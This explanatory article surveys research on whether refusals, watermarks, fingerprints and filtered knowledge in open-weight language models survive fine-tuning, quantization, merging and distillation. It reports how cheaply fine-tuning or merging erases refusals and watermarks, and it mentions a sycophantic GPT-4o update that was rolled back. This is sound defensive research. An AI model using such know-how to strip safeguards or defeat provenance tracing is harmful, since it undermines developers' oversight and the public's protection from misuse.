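# Can safety-relevant properties of AI models survive fine-tuning by downstream users?

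## What does it mean for a property to survive fine-tuning?

An open-weight model, such as those in the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, is an AI model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and change. Before release, the developer may train the model to refuse requests for help with a crime, keep it from learning facts that would help someone build a weapon, or put a hidden statistical mark in the text it writes. After release, the developer cannot enforce any of this. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in 2024 that developers who publish weights cannot withdraw access to them or moderate their use. When outside testers found an April 2025 update of the closed model GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,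 2026) points out that OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

Many users change the models they download. They train a model further on their own documents, shrink it to fit a smaller computer, blend it with another model, or use its answers to train a new one. Most have no interest in the developer's safeguards (the properties meant to prevent harmful use), and a few want to remove them. How much of the safeguards remains depends on what the developer built in, how the user changed the model, and how one measures the result.

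### Weights, and the ways people change them

A language model takes in a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The weights are the numbers the model uses in this computation. Small open-weight models have a few billion of them. Today's leading models have more than a trillion, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post by the AI company Thinking Machines. The file that stores the weights does not label which ones contribute to refusals and which contribute to good grammar.

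Training adjusts these numbers in small steps. It starts from a loss $L$, which is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

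Here $\theta$ is the list of all weights, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the size of each step. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. The loss is computed only on the new data, so if a step that improves the model's legal prose also weakens a refusal, no term in the formula measures or corrects the damage.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer parameters. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their scaled product to get $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices), $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072, less than one percent as many. $B$ usually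 starts at zero, so the model is identical to the original before the first training step (*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*, 2025).

Keeping the original weights $W$ fixed does not guarantee that a safeguard survives, because the model runs on the sum of $W$ and the LoRA update, which can behave quite differently from $W$ alone. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but the two methods seem to differ in how much they disturb what the model learned earlier. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) trained models on 20 billion tokens of computer code and then tested abilities the models had before. The fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 and the LoRA model 0.617. After training on mathematical text, the two forgot almost equally, and forgetting generally grew with the length of training. A trained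 refusal is also something the model learned earlier, so it plausibly fades in the same way, though refusals need not behave like general abilities.

Other modifications use little or no new training data. Quantization stores each weight at lower numerical precision. At 16 bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes; at 4 bits, which allow only 16 levels, it takes up about 3.5. Pruning sets some weights to zero. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) surveys the common methods, many of which choose how to round the weights, or which weights to zero, so that the smaller model computes nearly what the original did. Fine-tuning, by contrast, is meant to make the model do something new.

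Merging combines the weights of two models with the same architecture. The simplest merge is a weighted average, $(1-t)\theta_1 + t\theta_2$. A popular variant, spherical interpolation or SLERP, follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. If only $\theta_1$ has the property, a larger $t$ mixes in more of the model that lacks it. Gloaguen and colleagues note that people normally merge models descended from the same release, so using an original that never had the property as $\theta_2$ is a harsher test than everyday merging.

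In distillation no weights pass across at all. Someone trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of the old one, the teacher. The student may simply train on texts the teacher has written. With access to the teacher's probabilities it can instead learn to match them at every position, by minimising

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\; p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

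where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Whatever reaches the student this way has to show somewhere in the teacher's outputs.

### Which properties count

Companies that serve a closed model run it with other software, such as filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Casper and colleagues think it is worth publishing such filters alongside open weights, but anyone running the model can trivially disable them. Most watermarks for AI text have the same weakness. A program shifts the model's probabilities slightly, according to a secret key, before drawing each token. The user of an open-weight model can draw from the unshifted probabilities instead. A property can therefore survive in the sense that matters here only if it is in the weights, so that it already affects the model's own probabilities.

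Developers have tried to build quite different properties into models. A watermark is a statistical signal in the model's choice of tokens that the holder of a secret key can detect. A related property, a fingerprint, is a secret response or behaviour that identifies the model rather than each text it writes. Refusal is a trained tendency to decline harmful requests that the model could answer. Another property is the absence of dangerous knowledge, which developers pursue in two ways. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, but it may only suppress that knowledge. In that case, later fine-tuning can bring it back, which is called relearning.

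These properties should fail differently. Training on unrelated text can weaken a signal or a disposition, because the updates that fit the new text may happen to undo it, but it cannot teach the model virology facts that the text does not contain. If a model truly lacks that knowledge, there is reason to expect the gap to hold up well under harmless fine-tuning, but much less reason to expect it to hold when someone trains the model on exactly the missing material.

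### Harmless changes, deliberate attacks and copies

A property is durable if it survives modifications that aren't aimed at it, such as a hospital fine-tuning a model on its records or a hobbyist quantizing one to run on a laptop. It is tamper-resistant if it survives deliberate attempts to remove it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), a benchmark for such attempts, also counts accidental damage as "tampering", so its use of the term is broader than the one here.

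The same fine-tuning can count as ordinary use or as an attack, depending on its purpose. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, to represent ordinary use. *OpenStamp* (2026), which presents a watermark for open-weight models, treats LoRA fine-tuning on the same collection as an adversary's attempt to remove the watermark, and treats instruction tuning (training on examples of questions and good answers) and quantization as ordinary use. Both readings are reasonable. Readers therefore learn little from a label such as "durable" or "robust to attack" unless they know what the testers did to the model.

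A claim of tamper resistance also has to specify how much fine-tuning the safeguards withstood. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so a defence can only hope to make removal onerous. Researchers may measure the amount of fine-tuning in training steps, tokens, computing power or human effort. In *OpenStamp*, 2,500 steps cover about 60 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on models with filtered training data that ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. A determined group with modest funds could manage either amount. Casper and colleagues doubt whether resistance to thousands of steps is a meaningful barrier, since an attack of that size may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

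Copying a model by distillation needs a separate test because the student model starts without the property. Counting the fine-tuning steps a property withstands makes sense for a model that already has it. For a student, the test should check whether it ever acquires the property.

### Survival as a curve

All this makes "does it survive?" a poor question for a yes or no. A better answer is a curve. Let $P(k)$ be the measured property after $k$ training steps, and $U(k)$ the model's utility, meaning its general ability. The survival curve is $P(k)$ plotted against $k$, counting only points where utility stays near its starting level:

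$$U(k) \ge (1-\delta)\,U(0)$$

Hossain and colleagues set $\delta$ at 10%. A hypothetical model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and answers half the questions on a general test correctly. Two people fine-tune it to stop refusing, one with small training steps and the other with far larger ones.

| Run | Steps | Harmful requests refused | General test | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 95 of 100 | 50% | yes |
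| Gentle | 100 | 90 of 100 | 49% | yes |
| Gentle | 1,000 | 20 of 100 | 47% | yes |
| Harsh | 100 | 5 of 100 | 12% | no |

Whether the refusals survive the gentle run depends on the budget, because they last through 100 steps but not 1,000. The harsh run removed the refusals within 100 steps, but it also destroyed most of the model's useful knowledge. Without the utility condition, that run would seem to show that 100 steps are enough to remove the refusals. It falls below the 45% utility floor, so it is excluded, and the curve is 95, 90, 20.

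This happens with real models too. When Hossain and colleagues picked the fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful, regardless of its utility, its score on a general test had dropped from 59% to 18%. Ignoring utility can also make a safeguard look better than it is, since a model reduced to gibberish gives no harmful help either. A defence may also reduce utility before anyone tampers with the model, so the starting level $U(0)$ should be compared with an undefended model's utility.

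Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, reduce the curve to a single number, the first step at which the expected loss on the attacker's material falls to a chosen threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\tau = \min\{k : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_k)] \le \epsilon\}$$

If the loss never gets that low, $\tau$ is infinite. For a family of attacks, tamper resistance is the smallest $\tau$ that any of them achieves. It is therefore always provisional in practice, because a single faster attack lowers it, no matter how many slower ones have been tried. Durability is not defined by a worst case, so a fair test of it samples what users commonly do.

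### How to read the measurements

Watermark studies usually report the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). A detector scores each text and flags those above a threshold. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags a chosen share of unmarked texts, say 5%, which is the FPR. The TPR is the share of watermarked texts it flags. At an FPR of 5%, a TPR of 0.05 means the watermark is gone, because the detector flags marked text no more often than unmarked text. Gloaguen and colleagues report results at an FPR of 5%, while *OpenStamp* and *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) use a stricter 1%, so their results are not directly comparable. Small samples also make the results less precise. With 100 texts per test, as in Gloaguen and colleagues, chance alone typically moves a mid-range TPR by about five percentage points.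 Watermark studies often measure utility by perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a second model, so lower is better.

For refusals, the StrongREJECT score rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote or collected 313 requests that the major providers' models all rejected, and had a language model grade each answer:

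$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is scored 0 or 1, and the five-point ratings for being specific and convincing are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.63. A high score is bad because it means the model is both willing and able to help. A low score can mean either a refusal or a useless answer, since both get 0. An older method searched answers for phrases of refusal and counted everything else as a success for the attacker. It overstated harm by 0.48 on average compared with human ratings, while StrongREJECT's grader was off by about 0.01.

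To test whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge, researchers mostly use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a four-option multiple-choice test introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its questions cover material that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks what a malicious user would need, but they warn that a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to use the facts. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can score well above chance without knowing the material. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273 that *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts in the full set. They also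 ran a version in which the model never sees the options together.

Finally, utility often means accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions from 14 fields, including law, physics and psychology. Most questions have ten options, so guessing scores a little over 10%, and a model near that level has lost nearly everything the test can detect. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured 41% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model used in many tamper-resistance experiments, and 16% for the even smaller Gemma-2B. Hossain and colleagues use a sample of 560 questions to save computing time. With that sample, a score near 45% has a standard error of about two points. The 10% loss they tolerate is 4.5 points at that score, so a model close to the limit may fall on either side of it by chance.

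## Which watermarks survive quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning?

Anyone who holds the secret key can test a watermark before and after a change to the model, so watermarks are a convenient first case. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four watermarks against 24 modifications of Llama-2-7B. Compression barely weakened them. Merging with the original model weakened all four, and 500 steps of full fine-tuning on ordinary web text left none of them reliable. These results depend on what the signal consists of and how it gets into the weights.

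### Counting green tokens

The best-known watermark for language models is KGW, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, designed for companies that run their own models. Before each new token, a program hashes the previous token, which means that it turns the token into a random-looking number. With this number and the secret key, it splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. It then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. (Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.) If $l_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, the new probability is

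$$\hat p_k = \frac{\exp(l_k + \delta g_k)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i + \delta g_i)}$$

With δ = 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to each red one. If the green tokens together had 25% of the probability before, they now have 71%. The probabilities change little when the next token is almost certain. A red token with a probability of 99%, such as "Obama" after "Barack", still has about 97%. Predictable text, such as computer code and memorised passages, therefore carries only a weak signal. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each, their detector caught 98.4%, and the misses were mainly predictable texts.

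The detector doesn't need the model. It rebuilds the green lists from the text and the key, counts the green tokens, and compares the count $G$ with what chance would give in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

When γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens has a z-score of about 6.5, which about one in 30 billion unmarked texts would reach by chance. A text with 60 has a z-score of about 1.63, just under the 1.645 threshold for a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, so the detector doesn't flag it. At an FPR of 1%, a text needs 65 green tokens to be flagged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of z = 4, which requires 75 green tokens and wrongly flags about three in 100,000 unmarked texts.

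Because of this threshold, the share of texts detected (the TPR) can hide a gradual loss of green tokens. A model that typically writes 100 green tokens in 200 and one that typically writes 80 both have a TPR close to 1 at an FPR of 5%. Around 60 green tokens, losing a few more lowers the TPR sharply. At a TPR of 0.50, the median text is at the threshold, with about 60 green tokens, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

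### Putting the signal into the weights

Since the user of an open-weight model can leave out the program that boosts the green tokens, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, moved the signal into the weights by distillation. The teacher is the original model with the watermark applied to its probabilities. The student starts as a copy of the original model and learns to match the teacher without any help from the program:

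$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the step that boosts the green tokens, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of texts. The texts can be ordinary web pages, because the student learns from the teacher's boosted probabilities and not from the tokens that actually come next. In effect, the student has to learn a separate green list for each possible preceding token.

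For Llama-2-7B, this distillation took 5,000 training steps on about 164 million tokens, or roughly six hours on four graphics processors. The student's median text had a p-value (the chance that an unmarked text would score as high) of 7 × 10⁻⁹. By the formula above, that corresponds to about 85 green tokens in 200. The teacher's median text had about 103, so distillation lost roughly a third of the excess over the 50 expected in unmarked text. Distillation was much harder when the green list depended on the previous two tokens instead of one. The median p-value was then 0.1, and training for five times as long lowered it to 0.012.

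Two other methods edit the weights directly, without any training. The one called Unremovable, by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, draws one random number per token of the vocabulary from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and adds these numbers to the logits at every step. Some tokens thus become slightly more likely everywhere and others slightly less. The detector adds up the random numbers ε that belong to the tokens in the text:

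$$Z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon[x_t]}{\sigma \sqrt{T}}$$

Dividing by $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ puts the score on roughly the same scale as z, as long as few tokens repeat. Despite its name, this watermark is easy to remove. Gloaguen and colleagues note that no prominent open-weight model has a bias term (a constant added to each logit) in its last layer, so a user can spot the added term and remove it.

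GaussMark, by Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin, adds the noise to weights that the model already has, for instance to one large matrix near the end of the network. No component sticks out, but the noise no longer has a simple effect on particular tokens, so the detector needs a different test. It computes the gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to the chosen weights $\theta_r$, which is the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more likely:

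$$Z = \frac{\varepsilon \cdot \nabla_{\theta_r} \log p_\theta(x)}{\sigma \,\lVert \nabla_{\theta_r} \log p_\theta(x) \rVert}$$

If the noisy model wrote the text, that direction should align with the noise ε, making Z high. If the text is independent of ε, Z follows a standard normal distribution, so the threshold for an FPR of 5% is again 1.645. The test is slower than counting green tokens because the detector has to run a forward pass and a partial backward pass through the model for each text.

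### Four watermarks on Llama-2-7B

Gloaguen and colleagues compared Unremovable, GaussMark, distilled KGW and distilled KTH. KTH uses a secret sequence of random numbers to guide each choice of token. For every row of the table, they watermarked the model, modified it, and had it continue 100 news texts by 200 tokens each. They measured the TPR at an FPR of 5%. They consider this FPR too high for practical use, but chose it to suit the current strength of such watermarks. The fine-tuning rows show full fine-tuning.

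| Change to the model | Distilled KGW | Distilled KTH | Unremovable | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 8-bit quantization (INT8) | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Half the weights pruned (WANDA) | 1.00 | 0.79 | not tested | 0.97 |
| Merge, 30% original model | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Merge, 50% original model | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
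| Merge, 70% original model | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Web text, 500 steps | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Web text, 2,500 steps | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Mathematics, 500 steps | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Damage to the models does not explain these losses. The distilled KGW model's text had a median perplexity of 6.6 before fine-tuning and 5.7 after 500 steps on web text, so it became more fluent by this measure.

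With only 100 texts per cell, the fall from 0.35 to 0.22 between 500 and 2,500 steps on web text is about two standard errors, and the small ups and downs in the compression rows are noise. The choice of model also limits the results, because Llama-2-7B came out in 2023 and Gloaguen and colleagues used its base version, which continues text but isn't trained as a chatbot. Two papers from 2026 repeated parts of the work with 500 texts per setting and a stricter FPR of 1%. *OpenStamp*, from an unrelated group, tested Llama-2-7B again along with Mistral-7B. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* used the newer chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though it shares three of its four authors with the original study. Both papers also present new watermarks that should last longer, but the results below cover only the older methods. All of these models have at most eight billion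 weights, so how watermarks fare in much larger ones remains an open question.

### Why compression does little harm

Gloaguen and colleagues explain the results in the top rows of the table by the purpose of compression, which is to keep the smaller model close to the original. Methods that do this also preserve the watermark.

This can't be the full explanation, because NF4 and INT8 make no such adjustment and the watermarks survived them just as well. Both round to levels fixed in advance, whatever the model. It probably also matters that rounding errors have no systematic connection with the secret key. They make some green tokens more likely and others less likely, and over 200 tokens most of this cancels out. Distilled KGW also starts well above the detection threshold. If its median text has 85 green tokens, it can lose ten and still pass easily.

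The result also held at the stricter false positive rate. In *OpenStamp*, under 4-bit quantization of Llama-2-7B, distilled KGW fell from 0.986 to 0.976, Unremovable stayed at 0.994, and GaussMark rose from 0.846 to 0.854. The largest drop for any of these three methods on either model was GaussMark's, from 0.746 to 0.704 on Mistral-7B at 8 bits.

There is at least one exception. *MarkTune* (2025) presents a watermark built into the weights that aims for a better balance between text quality and detectability. At an FPR of 1%, its TPR fell from 0.964 to 0.754 after 8-bit quantization, the milder kind, and to 0.838 after pruning a fifth of the weights. The strict threshold exaggerates the damage somewhat. The chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one fell only from 0.995 to 0.981 under quantization. But GaussMark's TPR started lower in *OpenStamp*'s test and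 barely changed, so a thin margin above the detection threshold doesn't by itself explain the difference. Developers who want to rely on a watermark after compression would have to test that particular watermark.

### Merging dilutes the signal

Gloaguen and colleagues merge the watermarked model with the original, unwatermarked one. They use spherical interpolation, which is nearly a straight average when two models are this similar, so an equal merge keeps about half of each weight change that the watermark introduced.

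For distilled KGW, merging kept half of the weight change but less than half of the signal. A TPR of 0.50 implies that the median text had about 60 green tokens, 10 more than expected by chance. Gu and colleagues trained a student with the same settings, and its excess was about 35 before any merging. If Gloaguen and colleagues' model started from a similar level, the merge removed around 70% of the excess. Distillation spreads the watermark over many layers that work together, so halving every layer's contribution can plausibly weaken the signal by more than half.

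Unremovable did far better, with a TPR of 0.93, and part of its lead comes from a convention in the merging formula. The original model has no bias term, so its counterpart to the noise is a row of zeros. The formula treats zeros as lying at a right angle to the noise, and for a merge with a share $t$ of the original it multiplies the noise by

$$\sin\left((1-t)\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right)$$

At $t = 0.5$ this leaves 71% of the noise, where a plain average would leave 50%.

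Merging also damages watermarks on newer models. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* reports that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an equal merge with the original model cut GaussMark from 0.89 to 0.34 and distilled KTH from 0.90 to about 0.02. Distilled KGW on the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct had a TPR of 0.27 after such a merge. The merging method matters a lot, however. TIES, another popular method, discards the smaller weight changes instead of averaging everything. After an equal TIES merge with the original Llama model, distilled KGW still had a TPR of 0.80 on English text.

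The same paper also reports a more usual kind of merge, between two fine-tuned versions of the watermarked model. One copy of the distilled KGW model was fine-tuned on German and another on mathematics, and the two were then merged with equal weight by spherical interpolation. On English text the merged model had a TPR of 0.35, the same as each of its parents. On mathematical text it had a TPR of 0.08, against 0.25 and 0.21 for the parents. Most of the signal had already been lost during fine-tuning, and merging did not restore it, even though both parents came from the same watermarked model.

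This matters because merging is common and takes little compute. Over 40,000 merged models are publicly available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

### Why ordinary training removes the signal

Fine-tuning on unmarked text does more than disturb the watermark at random. For one position in a training text, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the logit of token $i$ is $p_i - 1$ if $i$ is the token that comes next, and $p_i$ otherwise, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives it. Averaged over many texts, this becomes

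$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_i}\right] = p_i - q_i$$

where $q_i$ is how often token $i$ really comes next in the training data. In a watermarked model, green tokens are more likely than they are in human text, so for them $p_i - q_i$ is positive on average, and gradient descent lowers their logits. For red tokens it is negative, and their logits rise. Every step on ordinary text thus works against the watermark, although nobody involved has the key or is trying to remove anything.

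It also works quickly. In Gloaguen and colleagues' set-up, 500 steps cover about eight million tokens, a twentieth of what Gu and colleagues used to train the watermark into the model, and the learning rate was still rising to its full value throughout. Gu and colleagues had already seen their distilled watermarks disappear under further training on ordinary text, and left the problem to future work. They suggested that distilled watermarks might still suit models that users are unlikely to fine-tune, such as finished chatbots.

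The web-text test is hard because its texts come from OpenWebText, the collection on which the model learned the watermark. The new training therefore uses the same kinds of passages in which the model learned to favour green tokens. A company's own documents would overlap less with those passages.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to make KGW survive fine-tuning. They estimated which weights later fine-tuning would change to remove the watermark, and trained KGW only into the others. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, this version had a TPR of 0.34, practically the same as the standard version's 0.35.

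LoRA did much less damage than full fine-tuning. For distilled KGW, still measured on news text at an FPR of 5%, the figures were:

| Training data and steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Web text, 500 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Web text, 2,500 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Mathematics, 500 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, 2,500 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

A watermark may not survive every use of LoRA. Gloaguen and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, and apparently kept the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a higher one to learn as much. When trained on mathematics, the LoRA model seems to have changed little overall, so it would be expected to keep its watermark. Its news text had a perplexity of 6.5 after 2,500 steps, almost the 6.6 it started with, while full fine-tuning brought it down to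 4.6.

The comparison is fairer on web text, where both methods had reached a perplexity of 5.5 after 2,500 steps. The TPR at that point was 0.52 with LoRA and 0.22 without. Some of LoRA's advantage may therefore be real, which would fit Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA forgets less of what the model learned earlier. *OpenStamp* applied LoRA more aggressively, to all the linear layers and at twice the learning rate, and all the watermarks it tested on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B weakened over 2,500 steps.

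LoRA on the attention layers cannot change the bias term that contains Unremovable's noise. The watermark's true positive rate was still 0.94 after 500 steps on web text, but it had fallen to 0.62 after 2,500 steps. The noise was unchanged, so the rest of the network must have learned to compensate for it.

### The watermark fades first in the model's new speciality

In the results so far, fine-tuning on mathematics seems to weaken watermarks less than fine-tuning on web text, but those figures come from news text generated by a model fine-tuned on mathematics. When Gloaguen and colleagues had the fine-tuned models answer mathematical questions, none of the watermarks was durable.

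The gradient above suggests a reason. It depends on the difference between the model's probabilities and real text only in contexts that occur in the training data. Under KGW, each preceding token has its own green list. Fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset repeatedly corrects the model's bias toward the lists for tokens common in mathematics, but rarely corrects its bias toward the lists for tokens common in news reports. That bias weakens only indirectly, because all contexts share the same weights.

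*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* tests this more cleanly, because it measured distilled KGW in several domains before and after each kind of fine-tuning. It first trained the watermark on English, German, mathematics and code, so that the signal was strong in every domain before fine-tuning. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Fine-tuned on | English text | German text | Mathematics |
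|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| French | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

German fine-tuning cut the signal in German text to 0.14, while the other two kinds of fine-tuning left it at about 0.41. In mathematical text, the signal fell to between 0.21 and 0.25 after all three kinds of fine-tuning, and with 500 texts per cell these values are hardly distinguishable. One possible reason is that mathematical answers allow few choices of wording, so the signal starts weak and any general weakening takes it below the threshold.

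The TPR in the English column is 0.35, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that a model fully fine-tuned on mathematics still had a TPR of 0.55 to 0.75 on general text. The stricter FPR here accounts for some of the gap, and the model and training data also differ. But these fine-tuning runs were realistic specialisations, with one or two passes through a full dataset, and they removed most of the signal even from text unrelated to the new subject.

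Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, is probably the most common specialisation. *OpenStamp* used LoRA to tune watermarked copies of Llama-2-7B on a standard set of instructions and answers. After tuning, distilled KGW had a TPR of 0.95 on news text but 0.09, with wide variation between runs, on answers to a separate set of instructions. GaussMark had 0.78 on news and 0.30 on the answers, and Unremovable had 0.97 and 0.71. Some of the gap between news and answers may not come from the tuning, since answers to instructions may carry a weaker signal than news even without it.

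Unremovable's smaller gap fits its design. It favours the same tokens in every context, so it has no separate signal for instructions that the tuning could erase while leaving the one for news intact. KGW ties its signal to context to make its key harder to work out from the model's texts than a fixed list of favoured tokens would be.

For tracing AI-written text, the most important detection score is the one for the domain the model was fine-tuned on. People who fine-tune a model on mathematics mostly use it for mathematics, and people who turn a base model into an assistant mostly ask it questions. If a watermark is still easy to detect in the model's news reports, that is only weak evidence that those answers contain it too.

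## Can a watermark or fingerprint be built to last longer?

Fine-tuning on ordinary text erases a watermark because each training step makes the tokens the watermark favours a little less likely. To slow this down, some researchers train the watermark in for longer, prepare the model for the updates that would erase the watermark, or put the signal in a different part of the network. Others make a signal appear in response to a secret input that ordinary training data never contains. These signals have survived best in published tests, but they only show where a model came from, not which texts it generated.

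### Training the watermark in for longer

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that a watermark lasts longer if the model learns it from more text. They tested this with distilled KGW, the green-list watermark, on a small model with the 2019 GPT-2 design. In the standard version, an already trained model learned the watermark from about 40 million tokens. A second version started from the same model but used about 9 billion tokens. A third started from random weights and learned language and the watermark together, also from about 9 billion tokens. The table shows the share of 1,000 news texts detected (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%.

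| Fine-tuning | Added later, 40 million tokens | Added later, 9 billion tokens | From the start, 9 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics, 500 steps | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Web text, 500 steps | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Web text, 2,500 steps | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The extra exposure helped most against fine-tuning on mathematics. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, 225 times as much training had gained only 6 to 11 points. At the stricter false positive rate of 1%, no version scored above 0.63 at that stage.

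Learning the watermark from the start helped it survive fine-tuning on mathematics, but this version did slightly worse than the longer one after fine-tuning on web text. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the model kept its watermark outside mathematics because it had never been trained on unmarked text before. If so, fine-tuning had no earlier unmarked behavior to revive. The table covers only news text, so it doesn't show how much of the watermark survived in mathematical answers, where it was weakest in the Llama-2-7B tests.

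GPT-2 also seems to be an easy case. Its standard watermark still had a TPR of 0.73 after 2,500 steps on web text, while the same kind of watermark on Llama-2-7B had 0.22. One likely reason is that a weaker model spreads probability over more possible next tokens, which makes it easier for the watermark to shift its choices toward green tokens. The GPT-2 model's text had a median perplexity of about 31, compared with 6.6 for Llama-2-7B.

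The cost depends on when during training the developer adds the watermark. At the speed of Gu and colleagues' distillation into Llama-2-7B, 9 billion tokens would take about two weeks on four graphics processors, which a model developer could afford. Watermarking from the start costs far more because the student needs a finished teacher's probabilities at every position, so the developer would in effect train the whole model twice. Gloaguen and colleagues themselves think the gain in durability is often too small for the watermark to survive prolonged fine-tuning.

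### Training against the erasing update

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the cause of the fading directly in *OpenMarkX* by fine-tuning a watermarked Llama-3-8B on different texts. Detection collapsed after fine-tuning on ordinary text but was preserved when the text carried the watermark. It also dropped sharply when the text carried a reversed watermark, which favoured red tokens. These results are what the gradient argument predicts.

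Their watermark, OpenMark, starts by making the signal easier to learn. A student of KGW never quite learns all the random green lists, so OpenMark lets the rule adapt to the student. A fixed text encoder summarises the preceding ten words, and a small trainable network $M$ turns the summary into a score between −1 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The teacher is the original model with these scores, multiplied by a strength δ, added to its logits. Training adjusts both the student and $M$ to reduce

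$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \text{average of } \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}},\; p_\theta\big)$$

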